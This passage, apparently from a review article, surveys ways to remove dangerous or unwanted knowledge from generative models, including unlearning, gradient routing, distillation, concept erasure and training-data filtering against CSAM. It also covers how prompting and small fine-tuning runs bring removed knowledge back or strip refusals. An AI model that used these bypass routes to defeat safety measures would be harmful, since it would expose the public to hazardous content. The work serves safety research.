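With 20 shards, removing one document means retraining one model, removing ten means retraining about eight, and removing a hundred means retraining nearly all 20. Sharding therefore suits a request from one person whose data is all in one shard. It would have saved no retraining for the 2,236 links in LAION-5B unless someone had grouped them in one shard beforehand, and anyone able to do that could have left them out of the dataset instead.

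Each model in such a scheme also learns from only a fraction of the data, which tends to make it weaker. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't apply the scheme to a model already trained in the usual way, and that even these cheaper methods remain very expensive at the scale of generative AI.

### Unlearning in the weights

Unlearning avoids most of this expense by starting from the finished model. The developer collects a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of examples of what the model should still be able to do, then adjusts the weights in a short round of extra training.

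Most of these methods work with the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave it 40%, the loss is about 0.9, and if it gave it 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the average loss. A simple unlearning method, known as gradient difference or GradDiff, lowers this quantity instead:

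L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting the retain set. But L_forget has no upper limit, so training can keep improving the total by making the model worse on the forget set, well past the point where doing so is useful, and can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights.

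*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) also uses a gentler version, MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every token when the unwanted subject comes up. This target is fixed, so training has a definite end point.

Another approach works inside the network. As a language model processes a token, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, or activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, scrambles these activations when the text concerns a dangerous subject. In the form given by Jin and colleagues, it minimises

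L_RMU = average over forget tokens of ‖φ_θ(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖φ_θ(t) − φ_ref(t)‖²

Here φ_θ(t) is the list of activations for token t at a chosen layer, and φ_ref(t) is the list the model produced before unlearning. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight given to ordinary text. The first half of the formula pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. The second half keeps the activations for all other text where they were.

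Li and colleagues published RMU with a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stand in for knowledge too dangerous to test directly. Random guessing should score about 25%.

Jin and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods on three open-weight models, tuning each method as its inventors recommended. The table shows some of the biology results for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before any further training. MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

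| Method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Raising forget loss only | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| GradDiff | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| NPO, which limits how far the loss can drive the model | 76.4% | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| PDU, a method from 2025 | 47.8% | 78.2% | 67.7% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

Raising the loss on the material to be forgotten, without protecting the model's other abilities, left the model unusable. GradDiff preserved those abilities but barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology. RMU removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing with almost no loss of general ability, which helps explain why later researchers so often use it as a baseline.

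The best result came from using PDU on Google's Gemma 4 to remove cybersecurity knowledge. The model's score on cybersecurity questions dropped from 50.8% to 25.1%, about what random guessing would give, while its score on each of the four general tests fell by no more than two points. But on biology questions, PDU lowered the same model's score only from 78.9% to 69.4%, while RMU lowered it to 29.2%. A developer can't tell in advance which method will suit a given model and subject.

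WMDP uses multiple-choice questions because researchers have no reliable way to grade open-ended answers on dangerous subjects. A model that scores 25% may lack the knowledge, or may still have it in a form the test no longer detects. The second possibility is serious because RMU, which is suppression in the terms used by Bogen and colleagues, trains the model to garble its own activations without locating where the knowledge is stored.

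### Erasing a concept from an image model

Developers of image models can do something similar with a single subject, style or person. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota et al., 2023) describes a well-known method, which relies on how a diffusion model's noise predictions change with the prompt.

Suppose a half-finished picture is x. Let ε*(x, c) be the noise that the original model predicts when the prompt is c, for instance the name of a painter, and ε*(x) the noise that it predicts with no prompt. The difference between them shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. Image programs normally exaggerate this difference to make the result fit the prompt more closely. Concept erasure trains a copy of the model to do the reverse. When the copy sees the prompt c, its prediction should match this target:

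target = ε*(x) − η × [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)]

The training changes the copy's weights to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the target, while the original stays fixed as a reference. If η were zero, the copy would treat the painter's name as a blank. A positive η makes it steer away from the painter's style. For a single pixel where the original predicts 0.7 with the name and 0.5 without it, the target is 0.3 when η is 1. (The full formula also includes the current denoising step, which both predictions share.)

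The developer can choose which layers to change. Changing only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits removing a painter's style. Changing the other layers also affects prompts that imply the concept. The researchers did this to remove nudity, because a model may draw naked people without being asked.

This method needs the name of a concept but no pictures of it, which is a considerable advantage where possessing the pictures is a crime. It also takes little computation, since it only fine-tunes an existing model. The main drawback is that nearby concepts may change too, because the same weights serve both. For sexual content, Gandikota and colleagues judged the method to be on par with training on censored data, the approach behind Stable Diffusion 2, and with a method that steers the picture during generation. That is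 a good result for so little computation, but even the censored model still produced some nudity.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training stores different subjects in the same weights. The weights that help a model explain how vaccines work may also help it explain how a virus spreads. Since 2024, several groups have tried to control where a network stores a subject so that the developer can remove that part.

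Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing how the network learns. During training, an error signal travels backwards from the output and indicates how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies the signal by a number that depends on the training example. If D(v) is the signal arriving at part v of the network, then

D(v) = sum over the parts u that v feeds into of α(v, u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

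The last factor measures how much u changes when v does. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the signal along that connection. A developer can therefore let a document on virology change only a few chosen neurons. The model still uses the whole network to make its predictions.

To test this, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to tell stories about forests and trees. They added neurons and directed the learning from those stories into them, then deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones and training a new model on the rest.

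They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In another model, the researchers directed learning about the word "California" to one position in the activations. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, although nobody had labelled them.

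The method made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the researchers routed more data. The problem was larger in a model with 700 million parameters, where they routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary educational web pages. A short round of repair training then mostly limited the damage to biology.

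Shilov and colleagues reduced this drawback with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched those parts off so that the model would learn to work without them. The rest of the data could change any weight, because it might contain unlabelled biology. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

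The paper compares the SGTM model with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model. It needed about 5 to 6% more computation than an unmodified model to reach the same general ability.

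A separate test with English and Spanish stories measured how much mislabelled material gets through. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, carried no label, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as a model trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter would have let all of it through. The share was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and none of their models was capable enough for a test such as WMDP.

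Gradient routing, SGTM and a related 2026 method called GRAM all require a developer to train the model from scratch. REX, a method by Jin and colleagues, instead moves knowledge within a model that has already been trained. It applies to "mixture of experts" networks, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.5, for example, every layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight for each token.

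REX adds eight new experts to every layer. They start as copies of the existing experts that hazardous text activates much more often than general text does. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, while the model processes general text without them and updates only the old ones. Two extra terms in the training objective train the router to separate the two kinds of text. The developer can then delete the new experts and publish the rest, while keeping a complete version for authorised users.

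After REX was applied to Qwen3.5, the published version, which lacks the new experts, scored 32.4% on WMDP biology, down from 83.2% for the original. Putting the experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so the developer gets two usable models from one. General knowledge scores on MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. All three models Jin and colleagues tested ended between 26% and 34% on both biology and cybersecurity, a more consistent result than any of the nine unlearning methods achieved.

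But these scores come partly from a second step, in which REX applies a light version of RMU to the remaining weights. On Intern-S2, another of the three models, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of old experts at random had almost no effect, so the new ones did hold some of the knowledge. Still, more than half of the reduction in this case came from RMU, which suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, so calling the whole result removal would overstate it.

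### Distilling into a fresh network

Because unlearning may leave knowledge behind in the weights, the remaining approach discards the weights. It uses distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of large models.

Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then use that model as the teacher for a student model whose weights start out random. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those contain nothing useful about a subject, the student has little to learn it from, even if the teacher's weights still hold the knowledge. In these experiments, the developer needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, because the distillation uses unlabelled text.

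Starting from random weights costs almost as much as training a new model. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues propose damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO, makes the student's starting weights from the unlearned model as follows:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise and β sets its strength. When α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and when both α and β are 1, it starts from random weights. A higher α erases more of what the weights stored but makes the repair by distillation longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computation needed to retrain a model on perfectly filtered data, and the result was about as robust to further training as the retrained model.

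The student also inherits the teacher's faults. One experiment tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with MaxEnt, the teacher still answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, but only 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and the student that learned from this teacher also did worse than the MaxEnt student.

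Results on a more realistic model were mixed. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between what they removed and what they kept. The researchers think the cause was too little training, since they had distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. A large developer could distil on far more, and one that already plans to distil its model would only have to add the unlearning step. The researchers expect that more training would eliminate the loss of general ability, but they have not tested this.

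## The case that no method can give a guarantee

Unlearning, distillation and the other ways of changing a model all aim for a model that behaves as if its developer had left the unwanted material out of its training data. Sceptics doubt that most methods achieve this, but their main objection is that even a model that did behave this way could still produce what its developer wanted to prevent.

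Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than 30 computer scientists and legal scholars, make the broadest version of this argument. They published a version of their paper in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Several of them work for Google or Microsoft, which stand to gain if lawmakers expect less of unlearning, but most of the argument rests on examples that readers can judge for themselves.

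### Five mismatches

The paper describes five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will do and what it does. The simplest is that suppressing content is not a substitute for removing it. If a regulator orders a company to delete photographs it collected without consent, a filter on the model's output would probably not satisfy the order. A developer may also have to delete CSAM from a training set even if the model never reproduces it.

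Conversely, removing data does not reliably prevent an output. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model still drew a recognisable Mickey when a user typed the character's name, because the set included people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World.

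This example is weaker than it sounds because the model had seen Mickey. It shows that a developer who removes one kind of picture can easily miss another that carries the same information, but not whether a model could draw a character it had never seen in any form. In practice, finding every form of a character is very hard. To remove Spider-Man, a developer would have to decide what to do about photos of children in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes.

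A developer who filters the model's output instead of changing the model needs a filter that can recognise Spider-Man, so somebody has to train it on pictures of him. Even if the developer removes the character from the model, the product as a whole still contains information about him. Facebook had the same difficulty when it tried to stop people from spreading intimate pictures without consent. It asked the people in the pictures to upload them to a tool so that it could recognise copies and take them down.

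A third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. A model retrained without one patient's records has still learned from the records of similar people. If a user enters the patient's address and other personal details, the model may infer an illness the patient wanted to keep private. Researchers usually judge unlearning by sending the model a set of prompts, so they learn little about how it responds to prompts that supply such details.

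Changing a model's weights also cannot control what people do with its outputs. A model that proposes molecules for new medicines cannot establish which of them are safe, so chemists need laboratory experiments and clinical trials. A detail about a chemical reaction may be harmless to most users but give the missing step to someone who has the rest of a dangerous recipe. This limit matters a great deal for knowledge about weapons, but much less for CSAM, where the image itself is illegal whatever the user does with it.

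The last mismatch is that unlearning also affects content the developer did not mean to remove. To stop a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer might have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice, which infringe nobody's rights. High-school chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without that knowledge.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should stop expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare generative models with personal computers, since nobody has managed to build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. A toaster can't help design a bioweapon, but it can do little other than make toast. They also think unlearning is unlikely to improve greatly in the near future.

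Even with better methods, the distinctions between data and outputs and between outputs and uses will remain. But only testing can show how often a model regenerates what its developer removed and how much else the model loses in the process, and the results may differ between a cartoon character and a laboratory technique.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "ununlearning" for when a user brings removed knowledge back through the prompt. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of large language models to carry out a new task from a description or a few examples, without changing their weights.

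They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Its developer wants to stop it from ever reasoning about tigers, so they retrain it without any mention of them. A user can still tell the model that a "tiger" is a big striped cat and then ask about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the concept "big" or "striped", but the model needs both concepts to reason about zebras.

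If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and X a set of forbidden questions, ununlearning succeeds when

M′(explanation + X) ≈ M(X)

Better unlearning would not help, because even perfect unlearning would only leave the model as if it had never seen a tiger. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that the developer must also filter prompts and answers for attempts to bring the knowledge back, and they expect these filters to have limits too. Training the model to treat a subject as off limits has a different drawback, because a malicious user can learn which recipe is worth pursuing by seeing which one the model refuses to explain.

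*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea. The researchers trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They then used another AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Given the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models performed well on material that the filter had kept out of their training. An additional suppression method made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but it failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplying the abstract.

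How much this matters depends on what the user has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find dangerous information with a search tool could also use it without a language model. A model may still help, for example by explaining a recipe that the user has found but doesn't fully understand. But a reliable laboratory protocol is much harder to supply than a one-sentence definition of "tiger", so removal can still be a real obstacle for someone who lacks the protocol.

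An image-editing model can alter a photograph of a particular woman even if it was trained on no pictures of her. The user only has to upload the photograph, as many did with Grok.

The same property can help the provider of a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could filter sensitive biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could access only when serving trusted users.

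### Concepts that the model joins by itself

Sometimes the user doesn't have to explain anything, because the model can combine concepts on its own. This ability is much of what makes image generators useful. A model trained on pictures of cats and astronauts can draw a cat in a spacesuit even if no such picture was in its training data. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs, far more than anyone could check one by one.

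Because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, Thorn recommended keeping pictures of children and adult sexual content apart in training data. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow its recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had yet tested whether leaving pictures of children out of the training data would work.

They chose to test the removal of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers anyone under 18 and includes paintings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body, because a model could learn from those too.

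### Finding the pictures of children

A developer that wants to leave pictures of children out of a training set must first find them among millions or billions of pictures. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods for finding them that use the picture, its caption or both. They checked the results against two hand-labelled sets, one of 10,000 pictures and the other of 2,000.

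The best method found 93.9% of the children in the larger set, but it wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults, so only about one in three of the pictures it flagged contained a child. On the smaller set, the best method found 92.4%, with 13.3% false alarms. That method would have needed an estimated 11,920 days (almost 33 years) to process the full collection one picture at a time, so the researchers used a faster one that found 87.3%.

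The best method detects 94% of pictures that show children. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of which show children, it would still miss about 8.5 million. People could label the pictures more accurately, but at this scale only the richest companies could afford it.

### Children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues tested what filtering achieves by training pairs of image models from scratch. The two models in each pair differed only in whether the researchers had filtered pictures of children out of the training data. One pair was trained on a varied collection of 2.3 million pictures, the other on 34.3 million pictures in which software had detected a human face. The filter removed about 27% of each collection.

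Asking the models for CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines a child with a second concept that the filter leaves in the data, and glasses can make it harder to tell whether somebody is a child. Paid raters scored, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses, and they estimated the child's age. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

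| | Varied collection | Face collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of children's pictures that the filter found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Requests needed for a 95% chance of success after filtering | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with automated improvement of the requests | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
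| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

Filtering made the task harder. It lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale, and a user needed a few more requests than with the unfiltered model. But if a user needs 12 requests for a 95% chance of success, each request succeeds about 22% of the time, and if a user needs seven, the rate is about 35%. Both rates are far above the limit of roughly 1 in 21 million for a defence meant to last 20 years.

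The filtered models also drew older children. With ordinary requests, the average apparent age roughly doubled to about 15, presumably because the models had learned what people look like mostly from adults. In some cases, the filtered models were more likely to produce images that looked like a painting or a doll rather than a photograph.

Fine-tuning undid most of this. After further training on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered model based on the varied collection needed only one more request than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other filtered model needed no more. When the researchers adjusted for style and quality, the children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict one particular child. This last result is less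 certain because it comes from tests with three child actors and five raters from the research team.

### What else the models lost

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked the models for pictures of a playground, a woman and a mother, 50 times each. With the face collection, filtering made it harder to obtain a playground, probably because most of the faces in pictures of playgrounds belong to children. Pictures of mothers became easier to obtain in some cases, but the mothers looked older. With the face collection, women and mothers also appeared more often as paintings or in other artistic styles.

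False alarms only partly explain the changes. A filter with fewer false alarms corrected some of these changes in the face collection, but in the varied collection it led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. A standard measure of overall picture quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer that relied on it could easily miss these effects. The researchers expect a larger training set to make the lost subjects easier to draw again, but not to correct how the model depicts them.

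These losses are mild compared with those of GLIDE, whose developers removed people altogether. Few people would reject a child-safety measure because it made mothers look older. But the losses are evidence of the fifth mismatch, and the filter gave little protection.

### If the filter were perfect

The filter missed some children, so a better filter might solve the problem. To test this, Creţu and colleagues looked for a concept that could not have been in a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after the developers of an existing image model had finished training it.

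Without fine-tuning, the model never drew the character, even though the researchers tried its name and 20 written descriptions five times each. This is the study's strongest evidence for filtering, because it suggests that complete removal can work as long as users cannot alter the model. It also shows that ununlearning is not automatic. Written descriptions were not enough for this model, although one that follows detailed instructions better might have come closer.

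Fine-tuning on pictures of Sprigatito then taught the model the concept. In 87 of 100 attempts, the model drew the character wearing glasses, a combination it had to compose itself. The name contains "gatito", the Spanish word for "kitten", so the researchers replaced it with a meaningless string of letters to check that the model wasn't relying on that word. The model still succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models.

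Sprigatito is an imperfect comparison for children. A single cartoon character always looks much the same, while children vary greatly and appear in about 7% of the pictures in the varied collection. A model trained without any pictures of children would also lack a much larger share of the information about people than this model lacked about Pokémon.

### Does "no guarantee" mean "little use"?

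As with search engines, the lack of a guarantee is not enough to reject a safeguard. A safeguard's value depends on how much difficulty it adds, and for whom.

For a hosted model, even a modest obstacle can be worthwhile in combination with others. Suppose a provider recognises half of all forbidden requests and closes an account as soon as it recognises one. If every unrecognised request succeeds with probability r, the chance that a user gets a forbidden picture before losing the account is

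r ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 80%, the user succeeds 44% of the time. If filtering the training data lowers r to 22%, the chance drops to 18%. Someone who opens five accounts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 95% without filtering. All of these figures except the 22% are illustrative. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only on its own and call for research on such combinations. They warn, however, that small barriers may not deter people who already break the law and have plenty of time.

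The number of requests may also understate what filtering achieved, because any picture in which the person looks under 18 counts. The average apparent age after filtering was about 15, so pictures of young children must have been harder to obtain than that number suggests. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM, but some American states impose heavier penalties when the child is younger, and offenders differ in the ages they look for. Creţu and colleagues therefore suggest that making a model so unhelpful to offenders that they stop using it is a more realistic goal than preventing all CSAM.

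It is uncertain whether the results carry over to commercial models. CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses, and most of the pictures in the study showed faces rather than whole bodies, so filtering might work better against CSAM itself. But commercial developers train on far more pictures. A filter with the same detection rate would leave more children in the data, and a more capable model would learn more from them. For this reason, Creţu and colleagues consider their smaller collection an upper limit on the difficulty, but that conclusion depends on a child wearing glasses being a good stand-in for CSAM.

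The stronger results in favor of data filtering come from text models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They removed individual words and passages instead of whole documents, because harmless documents often contain short stretches of unwanted material. GPT-2, an earlier model, learned some basic French, for example, from phrases scattered through its English training text.

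The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For a filter that removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model apparently doesn't need to know a subject well to decline to discuss it.

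The effect grew with the size of the model. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be harder to protect, and both claims can be true because the two studies measure different things. Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap can widen even while both become more capable. An offender cares only about what the filtered model can do. Rathi and Radford's largest model is also small by current standards, and they use medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, just as glasses are a proxy for sexual content.

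*Deep Ignorance* offers a possible explanation for why filtering works only in some cases. Its filters for biological threats took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the resulting models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with suppression methods. Yet other researchers who filtered out toxic language had found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, such as the details of a laboratory method, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can display without knowing any particular fact.

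They did not study pictures, but what a child looks like seems closer to the difficult end of that range. Children appear in a large share of ordinary photographs, and they resemble adults so closely that a model can learn much of what they look like from pictures of adults. A specific technique for altering a virus appears in few documents, and a model cannot easily guess it from the rest of biology. If this is right, the sceptics' case is strongest for abuse imagery and weakest for specialised technical knowledge.

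Even for technical knowledge, it is unclear how far the results extend beyond ordinary text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained their model of genetic sequences without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. When the 2026 study began, nobody had tested how much fine-tuning it would take to restore what such a filter leaves out.

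## How fine-tuning undoes removal

How much fine-tuning it takes to bring back unwanted content depends on whether the knowledge is still in the model's weights. If a developer has only suppressed it, a little further training may restore it, which researchers call relearning. If the model never had the knowledge, whoever fine-tunes it must supply everything it needs to learn.

A model can relearn removed content from a handful of examples or from text that doesn't contain the answers, and this sometimes happens when the person fine-tuning it didn't intend it. Teaching a model something new takes good material on the subject, and perhaps a lot of it. The two look the same from outside because in both cases the model starts giving answers it did not give before.

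### Refusals lost after ten examples

Refusal training is the simplest case, because nobody claims that it removes knowledge. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, on small sets of harmful requests and answers. They gave each model 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies received the worst rating. After fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

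Ten fine-tuning examples can't have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo enough to answer nearly 300 requests on subjects as different as malware and fraud. The model must already have contained most of the information it needed, and fine-tuning only made it more likely to answer.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The models may have lost part of their safety training, or training on helpful answers may have made them less likely to refuse. A company that fine-tuned such a model to tutor schoolchildren could have removed some of its safeguards without noticing.

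These models are long out of date, but later models have had the same weakness. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

Unlearning is meant to do more than refusal training, so it needs a stricter test. An obvious one is to fine-tune the model on the forget set and count the steps until the knowledge returns. The count alone is hard to interpret. If the knowledge returns after 200 steps, it may still have been in the weights, or 200 steps may be enough to teach it.

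To test whether an unlearned model still holds traces of the unwanted material, researchers compare it with an oracle, a second model of the same kind trained on the same data minus that material. They give both models the same further training. If the unlearned model picks up the subject no faster than the oracle, its weights probably hold nothing that helps. If it learns much faster, the advantage must come from what unlearning left behind.

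Building an oracle takes as much computation as full retraining, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that needs less in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They split the facts that a model should have forgotten into two groups, retrained the model on one group and asked it about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing one, such as the year the World Health Organization began its work, doesn't help the model guess another, such as the year of an unrelated battle. If the model then answers correctly about the second group, it cannot have learned those facts from the retraining.

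They also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. In other words, somebody who examined every weight of the unlearned model would be no better placed to work out the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the retraining serves as an estimate:

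recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on them

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU, to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others, using dates of historical events, general academic questions and a version of the WMDP test without overlapping questions. To calculate a recovery rate, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy after both had the same retraining. Among models that had lost little of their other knowledge, the rate was at least 88% for every method.

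That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovers to 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. But guessing alone yields 25%, so the model has regained 28 of the original 35 points above chance, which is still 80%.

A control experiment used made-up names with random birth years to check that the retraining wasn't teaching the held-back facts. A model that had never seen these pairs was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing.

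The invented birthdays also produced the one encouraging result. When Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, although RMU still did badly. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be less deeply embedded than knowledge from pre-training, and so easier to remove. Some researchers test unlearning on invented facts taught this way, so their results may be too optimistic. But this comparison uses only one set of facts.

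A high recovery rate shows that the model kept the knowledge, but the rate could also be low because the removal method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts didn't uncover others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### Why a little training is enough

A toy model makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that the early layers of a network store fact i with strength aᵢ, and that a later part passes it on with strength g, so that the score of the right answer is

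scoreᵢ = g × aᵢ

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 10 and g is 1, which gives both facts a score of 10. A developer can bring both scores to zero by setting g to zero, without changing a₁ or a₂. If someone then retrains the model on the first fact alone, a small rise in g has a large effect because each score is 10 times g. Once g reaches 0.5, both facts score 5, although the second never appeared in the retraining. In a model that never learned the facts, a₁ and a₂ are zero, so raising g has no effect, and training on the first fact leaves the second unknown.

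Real networks are far more tangled, but Deeb and Roger built one along similar lines. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays until the model got 98% of them right. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half must still have held the knowledge. They also required the model to keep other people's birthdays, so it couldn't simply stop answering questions about birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the target birthdays to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%.

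Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that ordinary fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, so it probably adds a wrapper too.

The most telling evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who gave unlearning the best possible conditions. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and an oracle on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages. To measure the remaining difference they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

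D = the sum of P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v)) over all tokens v

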